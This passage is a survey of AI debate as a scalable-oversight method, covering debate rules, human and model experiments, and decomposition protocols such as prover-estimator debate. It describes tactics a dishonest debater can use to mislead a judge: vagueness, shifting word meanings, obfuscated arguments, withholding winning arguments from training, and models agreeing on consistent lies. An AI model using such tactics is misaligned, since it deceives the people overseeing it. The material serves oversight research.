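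A stricter rule, the duty to answer, requires a debater to reply to its opponent's questions. Without it, a debater can avoid a damaging question by talking about something relevant but safer. But if the duty covers every point the opponent makes, a debater can exploit it by making many weak points. Ten false claims may take a sentence each to make but a paragraph each to refute. Competitive debate has this problem because judges penalise a team that leaves an argument unanswered.

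Irving and colleagues therefore want the opposite rule for AI debate, under which exposing one flaw in the opponent's case is enough to win, however many arguments the opponent gave. A critic facing ten false claims picks the one it can refute most clearly, which also keeps the debate short. A debater under this rule does best to make only claims it can defend.

Under this rule, an honest debater could lose a good case through one careless claim. Judges may also find the rule hard to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate in which Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. The judge may still believe Bob because of the emotional point, so the instructions would have to explain that he has lost.

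### How a claim binds its speaker

A relevance rule applies to one message at a time, but a lie can often be detected only by comparing a debater's messages. Kovařík and Carey therefore want debates to track each debater's commitments, the claims it has made or accepted and must stand by. They take the idea from earlier work on argument in logic and computer science. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews formal systems in which participants try to persuade each other.

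Prakken distinguishes three sets of rules in such a system. The protocol specifies which moves are allowed at each point, the effect rules specify how each move changes the participants' commitments, and the outcome rules define the result. A basic effect rule adds every claim to its speaker's commitments. Another might add a claim to the opponent's commitments when the opponent concedes it.

Suppose the question is whether someone took a photograph of a European street in the morning or the evening. The judge can't see the photograph. Alice truthfully says morning, and Bob says evening. Alice asks which way the camera was facing, and Bob says north. This is true and seems harmless, but he is now committed to it. Alice then says that the shadows fall to the left. Bob concedes this, because the judge could check it.

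With the camera facing north, left is west. Shadows fall to the west when the sun is in the east, so it was morning. Bob's two commitments contradict his answer, and Alice wins without the judge looking at the photograph. If Bob could withdraw his first reply and say the camera faced south, the same shadows would support his answer.

Kovařík and Carey write that such an exchange can end when a debater makes a claim that contradicts its answer, contradicts its earlier commitments, or is specific enough for the judge to check. They expect the need for consistency to favour the debater who describes the world as it is. Alice can answer each question by looking at the photograph, while Bob has to work out which replies will fit all his others.

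Leaving a claim unchallenged can also commit a debater to it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. By calling it the first mistake, she accepts everything before it. When Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and definition, she can't respond by rejecting those too.

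A judge may be able to enforce such commitments without understanding the subject. If Alice accepts that free functors are the left adjoints of forgetful functors, that there is only one forgetful functor and that left adjoints are unique, and then denies that there is only one free functor, she contradicts herself. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see the contradiction. Irving and colleagues ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they don't know, and whether a debater could hide a flaw in such a statement.

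Strict commitments also give a debater a reason to defend its honest mistakes. Irving and colleagues consider using a different pair of AI systems at each step, so that the system speaking seventh gains nothing by defending an error in the second statement. The judge would then have to score each step separately, which can be much harder than judging the whole debate, just as a novice can tell who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes.

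### Rules prompted by human debates

By having people debate confusing physics problems, researchers at OpenAI learned how much debaters can gain from vagueness. In the second half of 2019, they looked for rules that would let non-experts get correct answers from experts, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* (2020). When the dishonest side won, the researchers identified the tactic, changed the rules to prevent it and tried again.

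| What the dishonest debater did | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Avoided giving precise answers | The debaters name one claim in dispute, and the next round deals only with that claim |
| Steered the discussion away from the weak parts of its argument | A debater may instead argue about which answer is better, given everything said in the round |
| Exploited the fact that whether a claim is true can depend on definitions | Judges decide which answer is better, rather than which is true |
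| Changed the meaning of a word when challenged | Debaters may cross-examine each other |

The first change leads to protocols that repeatedly divide a claim into parts. The second lets debaters argue about the debate itself. Kovařík and Carey also consider a debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they warn that this question may be harder to judge than the original one.

Cross-examination addresses the last tactic in the table, which became a particular problem when debaters had only 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar idea. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are five primes between 0 and 10. It supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. It lists 2, 3 and 5 when challenged on the first claim, and 5 and 7 when challenged on the second. Each reply is defensible on some reading of "between", but the debater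 has counted 5 twice, and there are only four primes.

The honest debater could ask in advance whether "between" includes both ends, but it can't anticipate every ambiguous word. Cross-examination lets it ask later, by questioning a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which claim is now under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. The honest debater can also question several copies separately and quote their replies to the judge.

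If one copy counts 5 in the lower range and another counts it in the upper range, the judge can see the double counting. To avoid this, the dishonest debater has to settle every detail beforehand, and then one of its two smaller claims is plainly false. Researchers can restore an AI system to an earlier state, whereas human witnesses remember what they have heard since. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. They expect this to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

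The 2019 debates are good evidence that these tactics occur, since people used them against human judges. They are weaker evidence for the remedies, because the researchers kept changing the rules instead of comparing sets of rules on the same questions. The researchers also found no rule that dealt with long arguments whose error neither debater could locate.

### Comparing three protocols

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, directly compared three protocols. In the first, a proposer gives a solution and the judge scores it. The second adds a critique before the verdict, and the third also adds the proposer's rebuttal. The researchers wanted to know whether solutions selected for winning were also more often correct.

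Instead of training the models, they used best-of-n selection, which draws n messages from a pool and keeps the one with the best score. In a pool of N messages, the probability of keeping the one ranked r, with N the best, is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50, the best message has a 2 percent chance of being selected when n = 1 and about an 18 percent chance when n = 10. Raising n therefore imitates stronger training. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They could then vary how strictly they selected the proposer's and the critic's messages without generating new ones.

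Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the debaters, and the main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions came from three sets: LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (formal proofs).

Without a critic, stricter selection raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the selected solutions won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic reversed this decline and made the judge harder to exploit on the formal proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

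A longer debate also uses more computation, so the researchers let a lone proposer write as much extra text while thinking as the longest debate had used. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on proofs.

Selecting better critiques made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy. This can happen because a better critique helps only if it changes which solution the judge scores highest. Suppose the judge gives a wrong program 0.9 and a correct one 0.8. Ordinary critiques lower the scores to 0.5 and 0.7, which puts the correct program first. The best critiques might lower them to 0.2 and 0.6, but the correct program was already first.

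Training the critic may still help, despite this null result. The statistical noise was large enough to hide a small benefit, and the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter. The debaters also couldn't reason privately, so critics often named several false flaws before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. Since each critic spoke only once, the experiment couldn't test whether critics learn to save their best point.

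### Replacing opposition with mediation

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* describes a protocol, Disagreement Resolution, that draws on human mediation and lets debaters change their minds. Two AI consultants begin with different answers. At each turn, both identify the crux (the premise or step on which their disagreement depends), and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge gives the final answer.

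For comparison, the same consultants held ordinary debates, in which neither could change its answer. In "double consultancy", they argued separately and the judge saw both cases. The expert-level questions came from GPQA and SuperGPQA, which cover graduate-level subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The researchers kept 620 cases in which exactly one consultant was initially right. One pair of consultants was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The two weak judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

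The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent, averaged over both pairs and both judges.

| Questions | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24.1 | 56.3 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| SuperGPQA | 17.2 | 59.5 | 52.1 | 65.6 |
| HLE | 17.4 | 55.3 | 38.2 | 49.4 |
| All | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of questions, consultants and judge, and 8 of these differences were statistically significant. Overall, debate did no better than choosing at random between the two consultants' answers, which would be right half the time. The paper says that the interactive protocols generally beat double consultancy, but in its own averages double consultancy did much better than debate, and on HLE it beat both interactive protocols.

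The judges contributed little to the success of Disagreement Resolution. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The protocol is therefore about as accurate as the answers the consultants agree on. Always choosing the stronger consultant's initial answer would have been correct 64.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than the protocol was, although a judge might not know which consultant was stronger.

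In an agreement trap, the paper's term for both consultants settling on the wrong answer, no dispute remains to warn the judge. The consultants' stated confidence gave little warning either, because they were often highly confident when they adopted or kept a wrong answer. Judges who can follow the arguments may do better when they have a dispute to examine. In a further test with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Disagreement Resolution did 6.3 points better than debate on average with the weakest judges but about 3 points worse with stronger ones.

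The paper assumes that the consultants generally follow instructions and reason reliably. It concedes that if a model is fundamentally dishonest or adversarial, debate and Disagreement Resolution are "similarly vulnerable". The experiment could not test this because the researchers only instructed existing models and didn't train them under either protocol. In a zero-sum debate, an honest opponent at least has a reason to expose a lie. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but warned that without an independent definition of honesty, the two could agree on consistent-sounding lies.

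## Protocols that break a claim into smaller claims

Rules about relevance, repetition and commitment still let debaters choose where the argument goes. A stricter protocol fixes the kind of message each debater sends on every turn, so that the dispute narrows until the judge can settle it with one check.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the example of counting the prime numbers below some large number. A judge can quickly check whether any one number is prime, but can't check them all. So Alice states a count for the whole range and a count for its lower half, which together fix the count for the upper half. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left for the judge to check.

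There are six primes below 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. If Alice says there are seven, the debate might go like this:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count for the lower half | Alice's count for the upper half | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15, seven primes | 0 to 7: four | 8 to 15: three | Upper (it has two) |
| 8 to 15, three primes | 8 to 11: two | 12 to 15: one | Lower (it has one) |
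| 8 to 11, two primes | 8 to 9: one | 10 to 11: one | Lower (it has none) |
| 8 to 9, one prime | 8: not prime | 9: prime | Upper |

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. She could choose where to put the error, but there had to be one, because two correct halves would have given a correct total. If she had answered truthfully throughout, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

The judge only has to check some additions and one number. Doubling the range adds one step, so 30 steps are enough for all the numbers up to about a billion. The same method works for a long calculation. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about one step. This only works if each step completely determines the next.

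But Bob has to know which half is false. He can count the primes below 16 himself, but counting the primes with up to 200 binary digits takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ steps by the best method Irving and colleagues cite. They show that more rounds allow a debate to settle harder problems if the debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters will sometimes know that a total is wrong without knowing where the error is.

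### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

OpenAI's debates about physics problems showed how a dishonest debater can exploit a protocol that breaks a claim into smaller claims. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater makes a long argument with only a few false steps, and neither side knows which steps are false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

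Their simplest example is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors besides itself. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number made by multiplying two large primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which are extremely hard to find. Alice claims that the number has no factor below some value X and no factor above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to know which.

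If Alice keeps halving the range, Bob becomes less likely to find the factor. One of the two factors of RSA-2048 is smaller than its square root, so she only needs to cover the numbers up to there, which takes about 1,024 halvings. If Bob guesses each time, his chance of ending at the factor is about one in 2¹⁰²⁴.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work. An honest debater could explain that factoring is far harder than checking a proof of the fast test, so failing to find a factor means little. They are more worried about the physics problems, because they could construct similar arguments for every problem they were studying. In their recipe, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the procedure.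 After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

The judge can't distrust arguments just because they are long, since honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics problems, and one had about 30 claims when it was less than half written. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favor the honest side on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

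No simple rule about who has to find the error solves this. If Bob loses whenever he can't point to a false step, his opponent can win with a well-hidden falsehood. If Bob can win just by saying that a false step exists somewhere, he can defeat any long argument, including a true one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if a random search would probably find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

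They don't report how often obfuscated arguments won, and they note that the strategy's advantage was less clear in free-form debates, where dishonest debaters have many other tactics. Still, people found the strategy without mathematical theory to guide them, so AI debaters trained to win might find it too.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument. Bob reads it and points to a step he considers wrong. The judge checks only that step. If Bob doesn't object, Alice's answer stands.

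Alice can no longer win by claiming that RSA-2048 has no factors, because she would have to write out a division for each of about 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates. An honest debater who says the number is not prime only has to write out the steps of the fast test, and Bob can repeat them all.

The protocol is efficient for both the honest debater and the judge. If the full argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge answers the same number of questions however large T is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a person checking a long contract drafted by an AI system would have to judge only a small, fixed number of sentences.

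This approach works only for arguments that people could check in full if they had enough time. The debaters must also be able to predict how a person would judge each step. The main drawback is that Alice has to write out the whole argument and Bob has to examine it, even though the judge reads almost none of it.

Human judgments vary, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice reviews the published studies and leaves one out, saying there is a 75 percent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its method. Bob objects, so the question goes to human raters. If the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 percent, Alice wins.

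Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a limit K on how much the conclusion depends on individual judgments. If no judgment's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than K × δ. The number of ratings the protocol needs grows with K².

The number of human judgments doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it may still be far too large to collect. With K = 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, and with K = 10, about two billion. The honest side then wins with a probability of at least 60 percent, which repeated debates can increase. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for practical constants, and a version that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants.

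### Prover-estimator debate

For a large software change, doubly-efficient debate would require the debaters to document how and why every piece of the code works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims so that they can skip most of this. It also changes Bob's task from finding the false part to estimating how likely each part is to be true.

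Each round has three steps:

1. Alice, the prover, splits the current claim into parts.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the parts. He can also say how they are related, for example that exactly one of them is false.
3. Alice picks the part whose probability she considers most wrong. That part becomes the next claim, and she says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

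The judge decides whether the last claim is true.

Suppose Alice says that a program is correct because each of its ten modules works. One module is faulty, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one module is faulty and that each is equally likely to be the faulty one. So he gives the program no chance of being correct but gives each module a 90 percent chance of working.

Alice has to pick a module. If she says 90 percent is too low, she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when the module works and loses 0.9 when it is the faulty one. Since she can't tell the modules apart, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average she gains nothing. An argument with a flaw that neither debater can find no longer helps her.

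Bob could also make the same statement about a program whose ten modules all work. Each of his probabilities would be off by only 0.1, but his conclusion about the program would be completely wrong. Alice can gain 0.1 by picking any module. That gain must outweigh whatever Bob gained from his false conclusion, so the protocol raises the stakes as the debate gets closer to the judge. It also compares Bob's probabilities from one round to the next. If he gives a claim a low probability and then gives its parts probabilities that make the claim likely, Alice gains the difference, provided she said his first estimate was too low.

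How fast the stakes must rise depends on the stability of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, at every split, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The ten-module argument needs ρ = 10. If the designer has set ρ at 4, an honest Alice can't rely on that argument and needs a more stable one.

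The protocol rejects a true claim if Alice can't find a stable argument for it, and some true claims may have no such argument that she can find. A claim that rests on a long mathematical proof is a likely example, because a single false step ruins the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard these rejections as erring on the side of safety. They suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

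If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every part and has a stable argument, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ of a point on average against any opponent, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that guarantee is only 1/256 of a point, while the last round alone can be worth almost a full point. Training would need many debates to detect such a small advantage.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice is weaker in three ways:

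- It holds on average over many questions, so Bob may fail on a particular one.
- Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, as in any Stackelberg equilibrium, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.
- The proof constructs Bob's probabilities with a procedure that consults the true answers. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him.

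The bound on Bob's effort also contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor grows from 64 for two parts to about a billion for ten because the proof lists a probability for every combination of true and false parts. Bob may need less effort in practice, but the theory supports only splits into a few parts.

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) builds on this protocol to outline how a developer might one day argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It also identifies the risk that a debater deliberately never tries certain winning arguments, so that training never rewards them. UK AISI had no robust way to rule this out.

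An earlier preprint on prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and a revision dated July 2026 corrects the definition. They and Brown-Cohen have also published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems.

### Limiting how much depends on one part

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice splits her claim into parts and says whether each part is true. Her answers must support the claim according to a rule that everyone accepted at the start. Bob can then either show that the claim depends too heavily on a few of the parts, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a part at random and continue with it. After a set number of splits, the judge checks the part that remains.

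Their main example concerns a research paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone accepts that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says two thirds of them are sound and support it. If the assumption is not justified, the true share is at most one half, so she has misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers she counted in her favor (1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4). If Bob picks one of the papers she counted in her favor at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her, even if he has no idea which ones she misreported.

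If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, a single misreported paper could change the outcome. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive.

The measure of sensitivity comes from the theory of computation, where it is called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each part a weight so that any set of parts whose errors would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the sensitivity, ρ. Bob then picks each part with a probability proportional to its weight, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

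If Alice counts 66 of the 99 papers in her favor, it takes 17 errors to bring the number down to 49. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so the weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| What Alice says | Errors needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Bob's lowest chance of picking an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 99 papers support the assumption | 41 | 2.2 | 46% |
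| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All ten modules of the program work | 1 | 10 | 10% |

The claim that a paper is sound may still be too hard for the judge to check, so Alice has to split it again, perhaps into claims about the paper's data and methods. Suppose the debaters split three times and the sensitivity is 4 each time. A lie in the original claim then has at least a 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64 chance of leading to a false claim in front of the judge. Alice would usually get away with the lie in a single debate. But an honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every time, so the designer can repeat the debate 293 times and reject her answer after any defeat. A lie then has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving, because (63/64)²⁹³ is just under 0.01.

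With 99 parts in each split, the full argument would contain 99³, or 970,299, claims at the lowest level. The judge sees at most 293 of them. If the sensitivity were 50 at each split, reaching the same confidence would take about 576,000 debates.

The protocol also shows why the argument about RSA-2048 is untrustworthy. The claim that neither half of a range contains a factor has a sensitivity of only 2, which may be within the designer's limit. But Alice needs about 1,024 splits to reach single numbers, so a random search would need around 2¹⁰²⁴ debates. A designer can rule out this argument by fixing a small number of splits in advance.

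Counting primes has the same structure, because both halves must be right. If Bob picks halves at random in the debate about the numbers below 16, his chance of catching Alice may be as low as 1/16. For numbers up to a billion, it may be as low as about one in a billion. The protocol protects Bob when he can't find an error, but it is less powerful than the original debate is when he can.

### What the new protocol gains

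Li and colleagues claim two main advantages for their protocol over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee covers every question instead of the average over many. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, so Bob doesn't have to learn how this particular Alice lies.

Training could still be difficult. With ρ = 4 and three splits, a lying Alice might win up to 63 out of 64 debates, while an honest one wins them all. A training process that rewards single debates would have to detect that difference. Bob's weights are easy to calculate for a majority vote, in which all the papers count equally, but may take much longer to calculate for a complicated rule with many parts.

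Bob also contributes little, since ordinary software could calculate the weights and draw a random part. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies protocols with a single prover and no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, one of the paper's results covers calculations whose outcome stays the same when a small fraction of the judge's answers are wrong. That condition is a special case of low sensitivity. If random checks are enough for these problems, the case for training a second debater has to rest on problems that need more.

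### A limit on how few judgments are enough

Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no protocol can do much better than theirs. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the debaters split d times. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε, both when the claim is true and when it is false, Bob and the judge together need at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

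human judgments. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and 99 percent reliability, this is 63. The protocol's 293 debates use one judgment each, so they are within a factor of five of the limit.

The proof starts with a true claim and the lowest-level questions that Bob and the judge are likely to look at. If they look at only a few, there must be a set of questions that they will probably miss but whose answers could overturn the claim. If only those answers were different, the claim would be false, but Bob and the judge would usually see the same evidence and reach the same verdict.

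The limit counts the judgments that Bob predicts for himself as well as those the judge makes. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't break this limit, because Bob has to examine every step even though the judge may check only one.

Two assumptions matter here. The first is that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say about a question is to ask them, or to have a debater who can predict the answer. The second is that the lowest-level questions are all different. If ten claims reduced to the same question, one answer would settle them all.

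Real judgments are more closely connected than this. A reviewer who finds invented data in one paper will suspect the same laboratory's other papers, so one check can provide evidence about many claims. Li and colleagues doubt that the classical methods for opening the black box could work for people, because a protocol would practically have to read the code behind human judgment. They leave open whether some weaker assumption might help, or whether Bob could make better use of his own ability to solve the problem. The result therefore applies to the mathematical model researchers have used so far, not to every debate before a human judge.

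### What the protocols assume about judges

In Li and colleagues' model, a lowest-level claim is true exactly when the judge says it is. If reviewers habitually accept a faulty statistical method, papers that use it count as sound, and Alice has to call them sound to win. Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, distinguishes two questions: whether it would be safe to rely on the conclusion people would reach if they judged every step themselves, and whether training by debate leads to that conclusion. If people are systematically biased, relying on that conclusion may be unsafe, and then even a perfect protocol doesn't help.

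Random mistakes by the judge are also a problem. If the judge gets one check in a hundred wrong, an honest Alice has about a 95 percent chance of losing at least one of 293 debates, and a single loss would lead the designer to reject her true answer. A better rule would count her losses, because she would lose about 1 percent of the debates when honest and at least 2.5 percent when lying. The designer would need roughly 1,500 debates instead of 293 to tell these rates apart with 99 percent reliability, and the judge's mistakes would have to be independent.

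The judge, or whoever sets the rules, must also be able to tell whether Alice's smaller claims together settle the original one. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify this. In their example, however, journals may have rejected studies that didn't support the assumption being tested. Alice could then describe all 99 papers truthfully and still reach a false conclusion, and checking the papers individually wouldn't reveal the error.

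Finally, Alice decides how to split the claim, so she influences which questions reach the judge. A judge who answers 99 percent of ordinary questions correctly may do much worse on questions that a debater has chosen. UK AISI therefore asks for human judgments that are reliable on the questions the debates produce. A developer can't measure that reliability before training, because the debaters will choose different questions as they learn.

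## When the debate ends

Even a strict protocol leaves open how many messages the judge should hear. Kovařík and Carey settle this with the termination condition, T, the set of all dialogues that count as finished. A dialogue consists of the question, the two answers and the arguments so far:

t = (q, a₁, a₂, x₁, …, xₖ)

The debate stops as soon as its dialogue belongs to the set T. In feature debate, T contains every dialogue with 2N arguments, so the debate always lasts N rounds. Because the dialogue includes the question, a designer could also make the number of rounds depend on the question, such as two for a question about a restaurant and twenty for one about a contract.

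| Rule | A dialogue is finished when | Who can apply the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | It contains 2N arguments | Software |
| Depth limit | One line of argument contains d steps, each replying to the one before | Software, if debaters mark what they are replying to |
| Resignation | Its last message is "I resign" | Software |
| Judge's confidence | The judge is, say, 95 percent sure of the winner | Software, if the judge reports a number |
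| Nothing relevant | The latest arguments add nothing to the dispute | Only a judge |

A round limit caps the total number of arguments, while a depth limit caps only the number of steps along one line of argument. With a depth limit of two, Alice could raise the passport problem and Bob could mention the expedited service. That would end the line, but Alice could open another about the cost of flights. In the original proposal, a debate follows a single line, so the two limits have the same effect.

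Designers can combine these rules. A debate might end when a debater resigns or after ten arguments, whichever comes first. It might instead continue until the judge is sure and both debaters have spoken at least twice.

### Stopping when the judge feels sure

The holiday debate shows how much the stopping rule can matter. Suppose the person is 80 percent confident that Bali is the better choice after the two answers, 4 percent after Alice's objection about the passport, and 93 percent after Bob's reply about the expedited service. Suppose also that Alice has no good argument left.

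| Rule | When the debate ends | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The person is at least 75 percent sure | After the answers | Bali |
| The person is at least 95 percent sure | After the passport objection | Alaska |
| One argument | After the passport objection | Alaska |
| One round, or two arguments | After the reply about the expedited service | Bali |
| A debater resigns | After that reply, when Alice gives up | Bali |
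| Nothing relevant is being added | After Alice repeats her objection | Bali |

Requiring more confidence makes the result worse here, because the person is most certain when they know about the passport problem but not its solution. The 75 percent rule leads to Bali only by luck, since the person hasn't yet thought about passports.

Irving and colleagues prefer to wait for a debater to resign, because the next argument may reverse a judge's confident verdict. The debaters are also better able than the judge to predict such a reversal, because they know which arguments they still have.

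A losing debater has little reason to resign, because resigning guarantees a loss and another message might still persuade the judge. A designer who relies on resignation therefore also needs a limit on length or some penalty for continuing. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* did not penalize debaters for length, because a penalty might have led a debater who expected to lose to make worse arguments in order to lose sooner.

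There is also a case for ending a debate once the judge is confident. Suppose the judge's stated confidence always matches how often the judge is right. In some of the debates where this judge is 95 percent sure, another argument would bring the judge back to even odds. The original verdict would be wrong in half of those. Since only 5 percent of all verdicts given at 95 percent confidence are wrong, at most 10 percent of these debates could be reversed to even odds in this way. For this judge, stopping at 95 percent is a reasonable tradeoff if time is short.

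The disagreement therefore depends on whether judges' confidence is accurate when debaters choose what the judges hear. The judge in feature debate ignores that choice. In the earlier lamp example, it is 90 percent sure after seeing one switch, and it is completely wrong. People do somewhat better, but not well enough to make the confidence rule safe.

### A judge who pays for each round

The judges of the hidden-story debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, held in 2023, could stop after any round. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's final score was

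log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. For a judge who had put 80 percent on the correct answer, another round would pay for itself if it raised that figure to about 83 percent.

The experiment penalized length because it required a judge with limited time. Without the penalty, the debaters could eventually have revealed the whole story, but on average they revealed only 3.5 percent of it.

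| | Debate between people | Consultancy with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Debates were thus both shorter and more accurate. A judge who declared each answer equally likely and stopped at once would have scored −1, which is better than the consultancy average of −1.24. The penalty for length explains at most about 0.2 of the 1.24 points lost, and the rest came from the judges' verdicts. The formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A judge who gives the correct answer a probability of only 1 percent loses 6.6 points.

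Judges were overconfident even in the debates. When they ended a debate at least 95 percent sure, they were right 88 percent of the time. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round, and in another 8 percent, immediately after changing sides. These shares cover only about eight debates, and judges may also have ended many easy debates early and been right. Still, stopping right after a change of mind has the same fault as the 95 percent rule in the table above, because the other side gets no chance to answer the judge's new reasoning.

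The researchers propose requiring another round after the first one and whenever the judge changes their mind. In the holiday debate, this rule would keep the person from stopping at Alaska. Bob would get another turn and mention the expedited service, the person would switch back to Bali, and Alice would get her turn. Once she had nothing convincing to add, the person could stop. Software can enforce the rule if the judge records a preference after every round.

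### How many rounds are enough

Kovařík and Carey prove that, even in the worst case, N rounds are enough to make a feature debate truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N features (Proposition 9). Each debater makes N arguments, so either one can reveal every relevant feature and bring the judge's final belief to the truth, whatever the other debater does. Both ends of the interval of optimal answers therefore lie at the truth, and by Lemma 8 the debate error is zero.

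Proposition 10 shows that this can fail when the debate is one round too short. If the answer depends on N + 1 features and the debate lasts N rounds, the debate error can be 1 in the worst world. This happens with the earlier three-clause contract when it is debated for two rounds before a judge who considers harmless clauses impossible. For some questions, such as whether the number of 1s is odd, the error averages 1/2 over all worlds.

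These failures may not shrink gradually as the debate gets longer. The table compares three questions from earlier sections. The first two now depend on ten features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the flood question, each feature matters half as much as the one before it, and each argument reveals a whole feature.

| Rounds | Is the number of 1s odd? Error in every world | Are all ten clauses harmless? Error when they are | What share of the building did the flood destroy? Largest possible error |
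|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.969 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

Five rounds are enough for the flood question but help very little with the other two. To set a limit, a designer therefore needs to know how the features combine as well as how many there are. Proposition 9 also relies on feature debate's idealised assumptions that nobody lies and that the judge draws the right conclusion from every feature. A human judge might need several rounds to understand one fact.

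### Longer debates and harder problems

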